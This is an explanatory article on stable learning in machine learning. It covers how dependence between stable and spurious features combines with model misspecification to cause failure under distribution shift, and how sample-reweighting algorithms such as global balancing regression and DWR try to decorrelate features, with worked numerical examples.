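# Stable learning: does dependence between stable and spurious features cause failure under distribution shift?

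## What does stable learning say about why models fail on new data?

Stable learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to make models work on data unlike their training data. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Its theory assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Data from a later year, another hospital or another camera break that assumption, and accuracy often falls. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, a survey of the field by Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), reports that ERM models often do worse than random guessing when the distribution shifts severely.

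Stable learning began mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, around the computer scientist Peng Cui. The Stanford economist Susan Athey co-wrote several of its central papers. The first algorithms date from 2017 and 2018, and the research continues in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025). It aims to bring ideas from causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, into ordinary prediction, for uses where stability, explainability or fairness matters. *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), was an early public statement of that aim. Its abstract attributes the weakness of the best-performing models to their use of subtle statistical relationships among features.

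### Dogs in water

The standard illustration is an image classifier that learns to recognise dogs from photographs in which most of the dogs are in water. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on such pictures. They then computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the output, and found that both the dog and the water influenced it. Such a classifier is liable to miss a dog on dry land or to label a swimming cat as a dog, though the maps do not show how many errors the water causes.

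Suppose half the training photographs show dogs and half show cats, with 90% of the dogs and 10% of the cats in water. A rule that answers "dog" when there is water and "cat" otherwise is right 90% of the time. In a new collection with 10% of the dogs and 90% of the cats in water, the same rule is right 10% of the time. A rule based on the shape of the animal's head would do equally well in both collections, as long as the heads look the same.

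In an earlier version of the example, from *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass fails on a picture of a dog in snow. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017) attribute the failure to the high weights the classifier gives to grass features, which correlate strongly with the label in training but are missing from the test picture.

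### Definitions

An environment is one joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y. In practice it may be one hospital, one period or one style of picture. Two environments can differ in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcome, or in both. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays fixed. For example, a new collection may have more snow scenes, though every picture would still get the same label as before. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). For example, the same symptoms may indicate a different illness once an epidemic has started.

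Stable learning divides the inputs into stable features S and unstable features V. The definition in Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, is that some function f exists such that, in every environment,

E(Y | S = s, V = v) = E(Y | S = s) = f(s).

This requires that, within any one environment, V adds nothing to the prediction of the mean outcome once S is known, and that the function f is the same in every environment. The mean outcome given all the inputs is then also the same everywhere, so concept shift in the mean cannot occur. The distribution of the inputs can still change, in particular how S and V are related. In real data, V sometimes carries information about the outcome that S does not.

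The papers often call the stable features "causal", but the word doesn't always fit. An earlier paper, *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), gives the ears, noses and whiskers of cats as examples. Whiskers hardly cause a picture to have the label "cat", and the paper acknowledges that "structural" may describe such features better. The definition also allows V to be an effect of S, a cause of S, or unconnected with it.

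A spurious correlation is a correlation between an unstable feature and the outcome that can vanish or reverse in another environment. The correlation between water and the label "dog" is one example. In tabular data, the unstable feature may be demographic. Kuang and colleagues (2020) note that one ethnic group may be more disadvantaged in some places than in others, so a model that learns the pattern in one region or hospital applies it in places where it does not hold.

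### The claim and three ways to read it

Zhang and colleagues claim that accuracy drops under distribution shift because unstable features correlate with the label, and that this correlation arises because unstable features depend statistically on stable ones. In the photographs, water correlates with dog shapes, which correlate with the label "dog", so water correlates with the label too.

Under a slightly stronger form of the definition above, with the whole distribution of Y in place of its mean, the link from dependence to spurious correlation is a matter of arithmetic. For discrete features,

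P(y | v) = Σₛ P(y | s) P(s | v).

If S and V are independent, P(s | v) equals P(s) and the sum reduces to P(y), so V gives no information about Y. In this setting, then, V and Y can be correlated only if V and S are dependent. This result depends entirely on the assumption that V is related to Y only through S. If a hidden factor affects both V and Y, they can be correlated even when S and V are independent.

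The other link, from spurious correlation to lost accuracy, is an empirical matter. By definition, V adds nothing to the prediction once S is known, and the model has S among its inputs, so a model that had learned f exactly would not use V. Training must give V weight for some further reason, such as the model being too simple to represent f or having too few examples to estimate it.

Zhang and colleagues vary the wording, and so the strength, of their claim about why models fail. They say the drop in accuracy is "mainly caused" by spurious correlations, which are "intrinsically caused" by dependence between features, but they later call that dependence "a major cause" of failure. They could be making at least three different claims.

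The weakest version of the claim is that dependence between stable and spurious features is one cause of failure among others. A single case would establish this if a model failed and removing the dependence, with everything else held fixed, eliminated the failure.

A stronger claim is that dependence is the main cause of failure, accounting for most of the accuracy that models lose in practice. No single demonstration can establish this. Testing it requires measuring the loss from dependence under realistic shifts and comparing it with losses from other sources, such as changes in P(Y | X) or kinds of test inputs that the training data didn't cover.

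On the strongest reading, dependence is necessary for failure, so a model cannot fail under shift if its stable and unstable features were independent in training. One counterexample would refute this. The arithmetic above does not exclude a counterexample, because it rules out only a correlation between V and Y in the population, and a trained model may fail for other reasons.

Whether stable learning improves accuracy on new data also does not settle whether dependence between features causes models to fail. The method weights the training examples so that the features become independent in the weighted data. If accuracy then rises, that supports dependence as the cause, but weighting also changes other things about the training data that could explain the improvement. If accuracy does not rise, dependence may still be the cause, because the weights may have failed to remove it.

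### One environment and no list of suspects

The 2018 paper by Kuang and colleagues poses the problem of using a single training dataset from one environment to learn a predictor that does well across unseen environments. There are no test data to adapt to, no labels that say which examples came from which source, and no list of the unstable features. These restrictions are realistic. Liu and colleagues point out that modern datasets often merge several sources without recording which examples came from which.

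Other approaches to distribution shift need something that is missing in this setting. Ordinary importance weighting needs the test distribution in advance, because it multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of its density in the test data to its density in the training data. Invariant learning searches for a relation that holds across several training environments, so it needs data from environments that differ enough from one another, usually with labels to tell them apart. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst loss over a set of distributions around the training one. Someone has to choose that set, which must be large enough to contain the real test distribution but not so large that the model can predict nothing with confidence.

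Stable learning relies on assumptions instead of extra data. In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) assume that some structure linking inputs and outcome stays the same everywhere, and that there are also spurious associations, which come from when, where and how people collected the data and may change. Kuang and colleagues (2020) also assume that the observed inputs include all the stable features. Without a list of the unstable features, nobody can say which dependences are harmful, so Zhang and colleagues propose removing them all, which they call the conservative solution. This removes the dependence between dogs and water, but also the harmless one between ears and noses.

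Two scores, both from the 2018 paper by Kuang and colleagues, have become the usual measure of success. Given k test environments, and the model's error in each of them,

Average error = (1/k) Σₑ Error(e)

Stability error = √( Σₑ (Error(e) − Average error)² / (k − 1) ).

The second measure, stability error, is the standard deviation of the error across environments. For classification, Error(e) is the predictive error in environment e; for regression, the 2020 paper uses the root mean square error. A model with errors of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 in three environments has an average error of 0.20 and a stability error of about 0.17. Another model with errors of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 has a slightly higher average error, 0.22, but a stability error of only 0.02.

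Neither score is enough alone. A model that is equally bad everywhere has a stability error of zero, so the problem is defined as keeping both scores small. In their 2019 paper, Shen and colleagues set the stricter goal of uniformly small error on any data point, which a standard deviation over a handful of environments can only approximate. Both scores also depend on which environments the experimenters choose. If they vary the link between S and V to create the test environments, a method that ignores V is almost guaranteed to score well.

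Kuang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that the weighted model may do worse than an ordinary one on test data that resemble the training data. A spurious correlation helps prediction for as long as it holds. In the invented collection of photographs, someone who knew that all future pictures would come from the same source would have no reason to ignore the water.

### From treatment effects to prediction

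The idea of weighting examples comes from estimating the effect of a treatment without a randomised experiment. Suppose 80 old and 20 young patients took a drug, while 20 old and 80 young patients did not. The drug has no effect, and 50% of old patients and 90% of young ones recover with or without it. Then 58 of the 100 treated patients recover, compared with 82 of the 100 untreated. The drug looks harmful because the treated group is older. Age is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

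Covariate balancing corrects the comparison by weighting patients. If each of the 20 young treated patients and each of the 20 old untreated patients counts four times, both groups have a weighted size of 160, half old and half young. The recovery rate is then 70% in each group, so the treatment no longer appears harmful. With many covariates, an algorithm searches for weights that bring the weighted average of every covariate in the treated group as close as possible to its weighted average in the untreated group. Averages don't capture everything about a distribution, but the algorithm can also balance the averages of the covariates' squares and products.

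Studies in this literature usually have one treatment, which the analyst picks in advance. In prediction there may be thousands of features, and nobody knows which of them matter. In the 2017 paper, Shen and colleagues treated each feature in turn as the treatment and all the others as confounders. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same account of the method's origin. When "water" is the treatment, the weights should make pictures with and without water alike in ears, fur and everything else. The same balancing is then applied with "ears" as the treatment, and so on. If it succeeds, any remaining correlation between a feature and the label reflects that feature's own effect, so water should no longer be correlated with the label.

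Separate weights for every treatment would mean p × n weights for p features and n examples, which is infeasible when p is large. Shen and colleagues therefore look for a single set of n weights that balances all the treatments at once, by minimizing the sum of the imbalances. Interpreting the result causally requires the same conditions as in the original literature. All the confounders must be among the observed features, and each feature must have some chance of being present and some chance of being absent, whatever values the other features take. For example, if every dog in the data is in the water, no weights can separate dogs from water.

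The first algorithms handled only features that are either present or absent. A continuous feature, such as brightness or age, doesn't split the data into two groups to compare, so the requirement becomes that the feature be independent of all the others in the weighted data. If every feature meets this requirement, all the inputs are mutually independent. This extended a technique for evaluating treatments into a general method for prediction.

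## Why can dependence between features mislead a model even with unlimited data?

In a small sample, training may give weight to an unstable feature V because V happens to line up with the noise in Y. Unlimited data would rule this out, because every coefficient then settles at a fixed value, but ordinary training can still give an unstable feature a large coefficient. The papers on stable learning attribute this to misspecification, meaning that no model in the chosen family matches the true relation between inputs and outcome. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve leaves some error, and an unstable feature that depends on the stable ones may reduce that error.

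### The omitted term

In their 2020 paper, Kuang and colleagues derive this effect for linear regression. They suppose that the outcome follows

Y = S·b + g(S) + noise,

where g(S) contains whatever is not linear in the stable features, such as squares and products, and the noise is independent of the inputs. V does not appear in the equation, so its true coefficient is zero. The analyst, who doesn't know about g, fits a linear model in S and V by least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest average squared error.

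With one stable and one unstable feature, a short calculation gives the coefficient that V receives. Let U be the part of V that no linear function of S can predict, that is, V minus its best linear prediction from S. By a standard result about least squares, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficient of V in the full model equals the slope of Y on U alone:

coefficient of V = Cov(U, Y) / Var(U).

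U is uncorrelated with S by construction, so the term S·b contributes nothing to the covariance. The noise contributes nothing either. Only the omitted term remains:

coefficient of V = Cov(U, g(S)) / Var(U).

The sample size does not appear in this formula, so more data will not shrink the coefficient. Kuang and colleagues reach the same result through a pair of equations, one for each set of coefficients. They describe V as a proxy for the omitted functions of S. In the dog photographs, the model would give weight to water if water helped identify dogs whose shapes its family of functions handles badly, such as dogs seen from behind.

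V is a useful proxy for the omitted term g(S) as long as the relation between them holds. Kuang and colleagues still want to remove V's coefficient, because the covariance between V and g(S) is specific to the training environment, while g is the same in every environment.

The formula gives zero if g is zero. It also gives zero if V is independent of S, because U is then independent of g(S). The effect therefore requires both misspecification and dependence, but they do not guarantee it. For example, if V is a linear function of S plus independent noise, U is just that noise, and V gets no weight however strongly it correlates with S and however nonlinear the true function is. V must also carry information about the part of the true function that the model omits.

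The simulations in the 2020 paper are designed to meet this condition. In one setting, the unstable features start out as linear functions of the stable ones plus noise, so a model would give them no weight. The experimenters then keep each example with a probability that falls steeply as the distance between one chosen unstable feature and f(S) grows. Because f(S) includes the nonlinear term, this selection makes the chosen feature a proxy for that term.

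Penalising large coefficients does not remove the problem. In these simulations, the lasso, a form of regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, gave the unstable features slightly more weight than ordinary least squares did. Kuang and colleagues explain that the lasso keeps only some predictors, which worsens the omitted-variable problem.

### A worked example

An invented example that can be calculated by hand shows the full effect. Let S be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let Y = S². In the training environment, V is 1 with probability 0.9 when S = 2 and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Y has no noise, and the data are unlimited.

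The best linear prediction from S alone is −0.33 + 2S. It gives −0.33, 1.67 and 3.67 where the true values are 0, 1 and 4, so it is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. Its average squared error is 0.22. The omitted term g(S) is the true value minus the prediction, which is 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33 at the three points.

V is mostly 1 when S = 2, where the line is too low, and mostly 0 when S = 1, where it is too high. Knowing V therefore helps to correct the line. The covariance of U with g(S) is 0.089 and the variance of U is 0.126, so V's coefficient is 0.089 / 0.126, or about 0.71. The full least-squares fit is

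prediction = −0.31 + 1.72S + 0.71V,

with an average squared error of 0.16. Within the training environment, V is a real help to a linear model.

In a second environment, V's probabilities are swapped, so V is 1 with probability 0.1 when S = 2 and 0.9 otherwise. The relation Y = S² and the distribution of S are unchanged. The same model now has an average squared error of 0.66, three times that of the line fitted to S alone. Most of this error comes from examples with S = 1 and V = 1, which were rare in training and are now common. The model predicts 2.12 for these examples, but the correct value is 1.

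A small weakening of V's link to S is enough to remove the model's advantage. The error rises in proportion to the change in V's probabilities, and it passes 0.22 when they have moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.8 and 0.2. The possible gain from using V is 0.06, while the possible loss from a full reversal is 0.44.

Independence weighting removes V's coefficient. Each combination of s and v gets the weight

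w(s, v) = P(s) P(v) / P(s, v),

which is the share it would have if S and V were independent, divided by the share it actually has. Here the probabilities are known; with real data, an algorithm has to estimate the weights.

| S | V | Share of training data | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.0% | 0.70 | 21.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 3.3% | 3.67 | 12.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 30.0% | 0.70 | 21.1% |
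| 1 | 1 | 3.3% | 3.67 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 3.3% | 6.33 | 21.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 30.0% | 0.41 | 12.2% |

In the weighted data, V is 1 in 36.7% of examples at every value of S. It is no longer correlated with any function of S, including S², so its coefficient is zero. The weighted fit is the line −0.33 + 2S, whose error is 0.22 in both environments. With a finite sample, weights this uneven would make the estimates noisier, a problem that *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* tries to reduce.

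*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. With unlimited data, and with sample weights that make all the features independent, a linear model gives the unstable features coefficients of zero even if the true relationship between the features and the outcome is nonlinear.

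The other remedy is to correct the model by adding S² as an input, leaving the data unweighted. Least squares then gives the exact relation, with a coefficient of 1 for S² and 0 for both S and V. The error is zero in both environments, although V depends on S as strongly as before.

| Fit | Coefficient of V | Squared error in training | Squared error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and V | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
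| S only | – | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| S and V, with independence weights | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| S, S² and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example establishes the weakest reading of stable learning's claim, that dependence between stable and unstable features is one cause of failure among others. These weights keep the distribution of S, the distribution of V and the relation between S and Y the same. They change only the dependence between S and V, and the failure disappears. But adding S² also removes the failure without changing the dependence, so misspecification could equally be called the cause. Kuang and colleagues say that misspecification and distribution shift together lead to instability.

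Correcting the model is the better remedy here because it removes both the curvature error and V's coefficient. Weighting has the advantage that the analyst doesn't need to know what the model is missing. The weighted model also does as well across both environments as any linear model in S and V can. Averaged over the two environments, V is 1 half the time at every value of S, so it doesn't help a linear model, and no such model can have an average error below 0.22. A linear model with an error below 0.22 in one environment must therefore have an error above 0.22 in the other.

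Removing the correlation between S and V is not always enough. Suppose that V is 1 with probability 0.9 when S is 0 or 2, and with probability 0.1 when S is 1. The correlation between S and V is then zero, but V still tends to be 1 where the line is too low, so least squares gives it a coefficient of 0.77. Accordingly, Kuang and colleagues' proposition that V's coefficient will be unbiased requires the features to be mutually independent. The basic form of their algorithm removes only linear correlations, though the analyst can also have it balance squares and higher powers of the features.

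### How a small error becomes a large one

In the worked example the model was badly wrong about the shape of the truth. The 2019 paper by Shen and colleagues shows that a model that is only slightly wrong can have coefficients that are far off if its inputs are collinear, meaning that some of them are nearly linear functions of others. They write the outcome as

y = x·β + β₀ + m(x) + noise,

where x contains all the inputs, without a division into stable and unstable, and m(x) is the misspecification, which is never larger than δ in either direction. Let γ² be the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. This is the variance of the inputs in the direction in which they vary least. Shen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, least squares can miss the true slopes β by as much as δ/γ. This distance is the ordinary length of the vector of errors in the slopes. With the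 intercept included, and inputs of length at most 1, the bound is 2δ/γ + δ.

Least squares adds to β a vector Δ, which contains the slopes of the best linear approximation to m(x). The standard deviation of Δ·x is at most δ, because Δ·x approximates m(x), which never exceeds δ in size. But the inputs have a standard deviation of at least γ in every direction, so the standard deviation of Δ·x is at least γ times the length of Δ. The length of Δ is therefore at most δ/γ.

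Two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.99, the smaller eigenvalue, γ², is 0.01, so γ is 0.1 and a misspecification of 0.1 can move the slopes by 1. At a correlation of 0.9999, γ is 0.01 and the same misspecification can move them by 10.

In an invented example, S has mean 0, variance 1 and a symmetric distribution, and h(S) is +1 for the half of the examples furthest from the mean and −1 for the other half. Let Y = S + 0.1h(S), so a linear model in S is wrong by only 0.1 everywhere. Let V = 0.99S + 0.141h(S), which is almost a copy of S. The small difference between V and S has the same sign as the linear model's error, so least squares can reproduce Y exactly from S and V, but only by giving V a large coefficient. The fit is 0.30S + 0.71V. The misspecification therefore lowers the coefficient of S by 0.70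 and raises that of V by 0.71, which moves the coefficient vector a Euclidean distance of almost exactly 1.

This model has no error in training. In a new environment where V has the same mean and variance but is independent of S, its average squared error is about 1.0. The variance of Y is 1.01, so the model is barely better than always predicting the average of Y. A linear model that uses only S would have an average squared error of 0.01 in both environments.

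The training data contain almost no examples in which S and V disagree by much, so a model can be far wrong about how to divide the weight between them with almost no increase in training error. It continues to predict well if the correlation persists in the test data, but makes large errors when S and V disagree.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the misspecification lies along the direction where the inputs vary least. Most misspecifications move the slopes by less than the bound. In the example with Y = S², after rescaling both inputs to variance 1, the bound is about 1.17 and the slopes move by 0.41.

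The simulation in the 2019 paper deliberately uses the worst direction by setting m(x) to x·v, where v is the unit vector along which the inputs vary least. This moves the slopes by the full amount. But x·v is linear in the inputs, so a linear model can represent it exactly, and with unlimited data no reweighting would change the fitted slopes. The term counts as an error only because Shen and colleagues treat x·β as the stable part of the relation and allow m to differ between environments. That departs slightly from pure covariate shift, in which the mean outcome given the inputs is the same in every environment.

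When m is nonlinear, weights help by raising γ. Weighting changes the distribution of the inputs, so the bound then depends on γ², the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. If the weights leave p standardised inputs with pairwise correlations no larger than ξ, γ² is at least 1 − (p − 1)ξ. For ten inputs with remaining correlations of at most 0.05, γ² is at least 0.55, so the slopes can move by at most 1.35δ. With perfect decorrelation, they can move by at most δ. This is weaker than the result for independence, which brings V's coefficient to zero, but it requires only that the inputs be uncorrelated.

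The bound also shows that collinearity alone cannot move the slopes when data are unlimited. Collinearity magnifies an existing error in the model, so if the model is correct (δ is zero), the slopes do not move for any γ above zero.

### Weights matter only when the model is wrong

Statisticians established the underlying principle before stable learning existed. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. Least squares is the special case with normally distributed noise. Shimodaira showed that, as the sample grows, the best weights for a misspecified model are the ratio of the test density of the inputs to their training density. For a correctly specified model, equal weights are best. For moderate samples,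 the best weights lie between equal weights and the density ratio.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain the result in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* with the same kind of case as the worked example, a quadratic true function and a linear model. No line fits the curve everywhere, so the best line depends on where the data lie, and weights determine which region counts most. If the model family contains the true function, that function is best in every region, and the weights don't change which function is best.

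Work on regression that does not assume the model is correct states the same principle in terms of coefficients. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) splits any outcome into a linear part, a nonlinear remainder and noise, and shows that the remainder makes the slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates this with a single curve whose best-fitting line changes with the input distribution. *Models as Approximations, Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a fitted quantity as well-specified if it does not depend on the input distribution.

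By that definition, V's coefficient in the worked example is misspecified. Least squares gives 0.71 in the training environment, −0.71 in the swapped one and 0 if S and V are independent, although Y = S² in all three. If S² is included as an input, V's coefficient is 0 in all three environments. For slopes to be well-specified, only the mean outcome has to be linear in the inputs. The noise may have any shape, and its variance may differ between regions.

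Shimodaira's theorem supports stable learning's diagnosis more directly than its remedy, because the theorem's optimal weights are chosen for a known test distribution. If the analyst in the worked example knew that V's probabilities would be swapped, those weights would produce the fit 0.40 + 1.72S − 0.71V, whose error in the new environment is 0.16, compared with 0.22 for independence weights. Independence weights are a hedge for an analyst who doesn't know which environment is coming, and the theorem doesn't show that they are optimal in any particular environment.

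### Is a better model enough?

If misspecification is necessary for the effect, one could avoid it by using a family of models rich enough to contain the truth. The strongest theoretical support for this comes from Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* proves that when the family contains the truth, unweighted maximum likelihood is minimax optimal under covariate shift, meaning that with a large enough sample, no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Shimodaira had compared it only with weighted maximum likelihood. The paper also proves that in some misspecified cases, unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the wrong answer and weighting by the density ratio corrects this.

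Their formula for the error clarifies what dependence does when the model is correct. For linear regression, the extra error on test data is proportional to

trace(M_test · M_train⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training examples and each M is the matrix of average squares and products of the inputs. Take two inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are uncorrelated in both training and test data, the trace is 2. If their correlation is 0.99 in training and 0 in the test data, it is about 100. Collinearity thus makes the extra error about fifty times as large at the same sample size, even with a correct model. But the error still shrinks to zero as n grows, and the optimality result means that reweighting cannot improve on it by much in the worst case. That result covers all coefficient values within some neighbourhood, so a method that uses further knowledge, for example that most coefficients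 are zero, might still do better.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so large that the well-specified case is a good approximation to practice. Their argument concerns flexible models such as neural networks, and it doesn't prove that any given network can represent the true function. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that flexibility alone doesn't guarantee correct specification. They study kernel ridge regression, which can fit a wide range of curves, and find that it too converges to a function that depends on the weights if the true function lies outside its family. This may happen when the family contains only smooth functions and the true function has jumps. They agree, however, that greater capacity brings a model closer to the well-specified case and so makes it less sensitive to covariate shift.

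An old objection to weighting is that a complex enough model makes it unnecessary. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) accept that covariate shift affects parameter learning only when the model is too simple, but reply that very complex models have huge variance when data are limited. In practice, analysts usually use cross-validation to find a model that is complex enough but not too complex. They fit each candidate to part of the data and measure its error on the rest. Under covariate shift, that error is a biased estimate of error on the test distribution, because the held-out examples come from the training distribution.

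In the worked example, whether this reply holds depends on the candidate models. If they are S alone and S with V, cross-validation selects the model with V, which has the lower error (0.16 versus 0.22) but fails after the swap. If a model with S² is also a candidate, cross-validation with unlimited data selects that one, because its error is zero, and V drops out. With a few dozen noisy examples and hundreds of possible squares and products, the right term would be much harder to find. Some misspecification is then likely to remain, and the harm it does depends on how closely the unstable features track what the model has left out.

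## How are training examples weighted so that features become independent?

The worked example calculated the weights from known probabilities, with only one stable and one unstable feature. With real data, an algorithm has to work out the weights from a finite table with many columns, none labelled stable or unstable. The main algorithms are global balancing regression, decorrelated weighting regression (DWR) and the sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO). They differ in how they measure dependence and how they search for weights that reduce it.

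### Why remove every dependence?

Only dependence between stable features (S) and unstable features (V) does harm, so an analyst who knew which features were stable could ignore dependence within each group. With ten features, five of them stable, that would leave 25 of the 45 pairs to make independent.

Without labels showing which features belong to S and which to V, dependence within any of the 45 pairs might be harmful, because one feature could be in S and the other in V. If all the features are mutually independent, S is independent of V whatever the true division is.

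However, stable features are often strongly correlated with one another, and removing those correlations makes the weights more uneven than necessary. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) and *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* both give this as a reason the methods need very large samples.

Shen and colleagues (2017) keep every feature in the model and rely on the weights to shrink the coefficients of the unstable ones. They object to selecting the stable features first and then fitting an ordinary model to those alone, arguing that the result is sensitive to the threshold for keeping a feature and that a procedure in separate steps is hard to optimise.

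The algorithms can be compared on an invented dataset of eight photographs, four with dog shapes and four with cat shapes. Three of the dogs and one of the cats are in water, and the rest are on land. If the dog on land and the cat in water each get a weight of 2, and the other six photographs each get 2/3, then each of the four combinations of shape and background has a total weight of 2, which makes shape and background independent. All three algorithms can produce these weights, each by a different method.

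### Global balancing regression

Global balancing regression (Kuang et al., 2018) has the same objective as an earlier classification method, causally regularized logistic regression (Shen et al., 2017). Both methods require every feature and outcome to be 0 or 1.

As described earlier, each feature takes a turn as the treatment, and a single set of weights has to balance the other features every time. The total imbalance is

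Imbalance(w) = Σⱼ ‖ mean_w(X₋ⱼ | Xⱼ = 1) − mean_w(X₋ⱼ | Xⱼ = 0) ‖²,

where X₋ⱼ contains every feature except j, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences. In the eight photographs, with equal weights, three quarters of the dog pictures contain water but only a quarter of the cat pictures do, a difference of 0.5. With water as the treatment, the difference in dog shapes is also 0.5, so the imbalance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With weights of 2 and 2/3 it is zero.

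The algorithm looks for weights w and coefficients β together. It minimises the weighted loss of a logistic regression,

Σᵢ wᵢ · log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · xᵢβ)),

where yᵢ is +1 or −1, subject to several limits. The imbalance must stay below a chosen level, and no weight may be negative. A limit on the sum of the squared weights prevents a few examples from dominating the fit. The weights must also add up to roughly 1. Otherwise the algorithm could set them all to zero, which would make the loss zero as well. Finally, there are limits on the absolute and squared sizes of the coefficients, as in ordinary penalised regression.

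In practice, the limits become penalties that the algorithm adds to the loss. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose starting values for the weights and coefficients.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the coefficients, which is an ordinary penalised logistic regression on weighted data.
3. Hold the coefficients fixed and update the weights by gradient descent, moving them in small steps that lower the total. Each weight is the square of an unrestricted number, so it cannot become negative.
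4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops changing.

The output is a set of weights and a set of coefficients. Predictions for new examples use only the coefficients.

The features must be binary, which makes continuous features harder to handle. Shen and colleagues suggest cutting a continuous feature into bins and giving each bin its own column. But with three or more bins, the columns are mutually exclusive. Someone in the column for ages 20 to 29 is never in the column for ages 30 to 39, so no weights can make the two columns independent without dropping one of the groups. For a dataset of advertising responses, Kuang and colleagues instead split each feature at its mean and kept only features for which between 20% and 80% of users had the value 1. This avoids mutually exclusive columns and makes extreme weights less likely, but it loses detail on each side of the mean, and the 20%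 to 80% rule could discard a stable feature.

### The deep version

Full independence requires every combination of feature values to appear in the data, because weights cannot create a missing combination. Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 combinations, but the largest training sets in Kuang and colleagues' simulations had 4,000 examples. Matching the means of features pair by pair is a much weaker requirement, but it also becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows.

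Deep global balancing regression uses an autoencoder to try to reduce the problem. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses the features into a shorter list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the features from the code. Training minimises the reconstruction error, so the code has to retain most of the information in the features.

The treatments are still the original features. For each feature j, the algorithm sets column j to zero, passes the remaining features through the encoder, and compares the weighted mean codes of the examples with Xⱼ = 1 and those with Xⱼ = 0. The logistic regression takes the code as input instead of the raw features. The full objective is the sum of the prediction loss, the imbalance of the codes, the reconstruction error and the penalties. Each round of training updates the example weights, the regression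 coefficients and the network in turn.

Kuang and colleagues give two reasons to expect the deep version to improve results. A code with fewer dimensions is easier to balance without extreme weights, and a nonlinear encoder can capture interactions between stable features that logistic regression would miss. Because capturing these interactions can reduce misspecification, an improvement could come from a better model as well as from better balance.

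Their argument for the first reason relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem that any finite set of points can be mapped to a low-dimensional space while nearly preserving the distances between them. The lemma guarantees only that such a map exists, and an autoencoder trained on reconstruction and prediction may not find it. Equal mean codes also don't guarantee equal means of the original features, because the encoder is nonlinear.

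### Decorrelated weighting regression

DWR, from the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues, extends the approach to continuous features and continuous outcomes. It therefore needs a measure of dependence that does not compare two groups. Kuang and colleagues begin with a condition for two features to be independent: for all whole-number powers a and b, the mean of Xⱼᵃ·Xₖᵇ equals the mean of Xⱼᵃ times the mean of Xₖᵇ. No algorithm can enforce infinitely many equations on a finite sample. DWR therefore keeps only the equation with a = b = 1, which states that the covariance is zero. The quantity to reduce is the sum of the squared weighted covariances,

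L(w) = Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ ( (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼxᵢₖ − (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢₖ )².

In the eight photographs, with a dog shape and water each coded as 1, the mean of the product is 3/8 and the product of the means is 1/4, so the covariance is 0.125. This equals the 0.5 difference in means from global balancing, multiplied by the share of dogs and the share of cats. For two binary features, the covariance is zero exactly when the difference in means is zero, so DWR and global balancing regression have the same goal on binary data. On continuous data, the covariance also depends on the units of measurement. A length would add far more to the sum in millimetres than in metres, unless the analyst standardises the features first.

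DWR minimises the weighted squared error of a linear regression, Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)², while keeping L(w) below a limit. It also limits the mean squared weight and the absolute size of the coefficients, keeps the average weight close to 1, and excludes negative weights. Many sets of weights can bring the covariances to zero, and the limit on the mean squared weight favours the most even set. The algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and every coefficient at 0, then alternates between gradient steps for the weights and for the coefficients until the loss converges.

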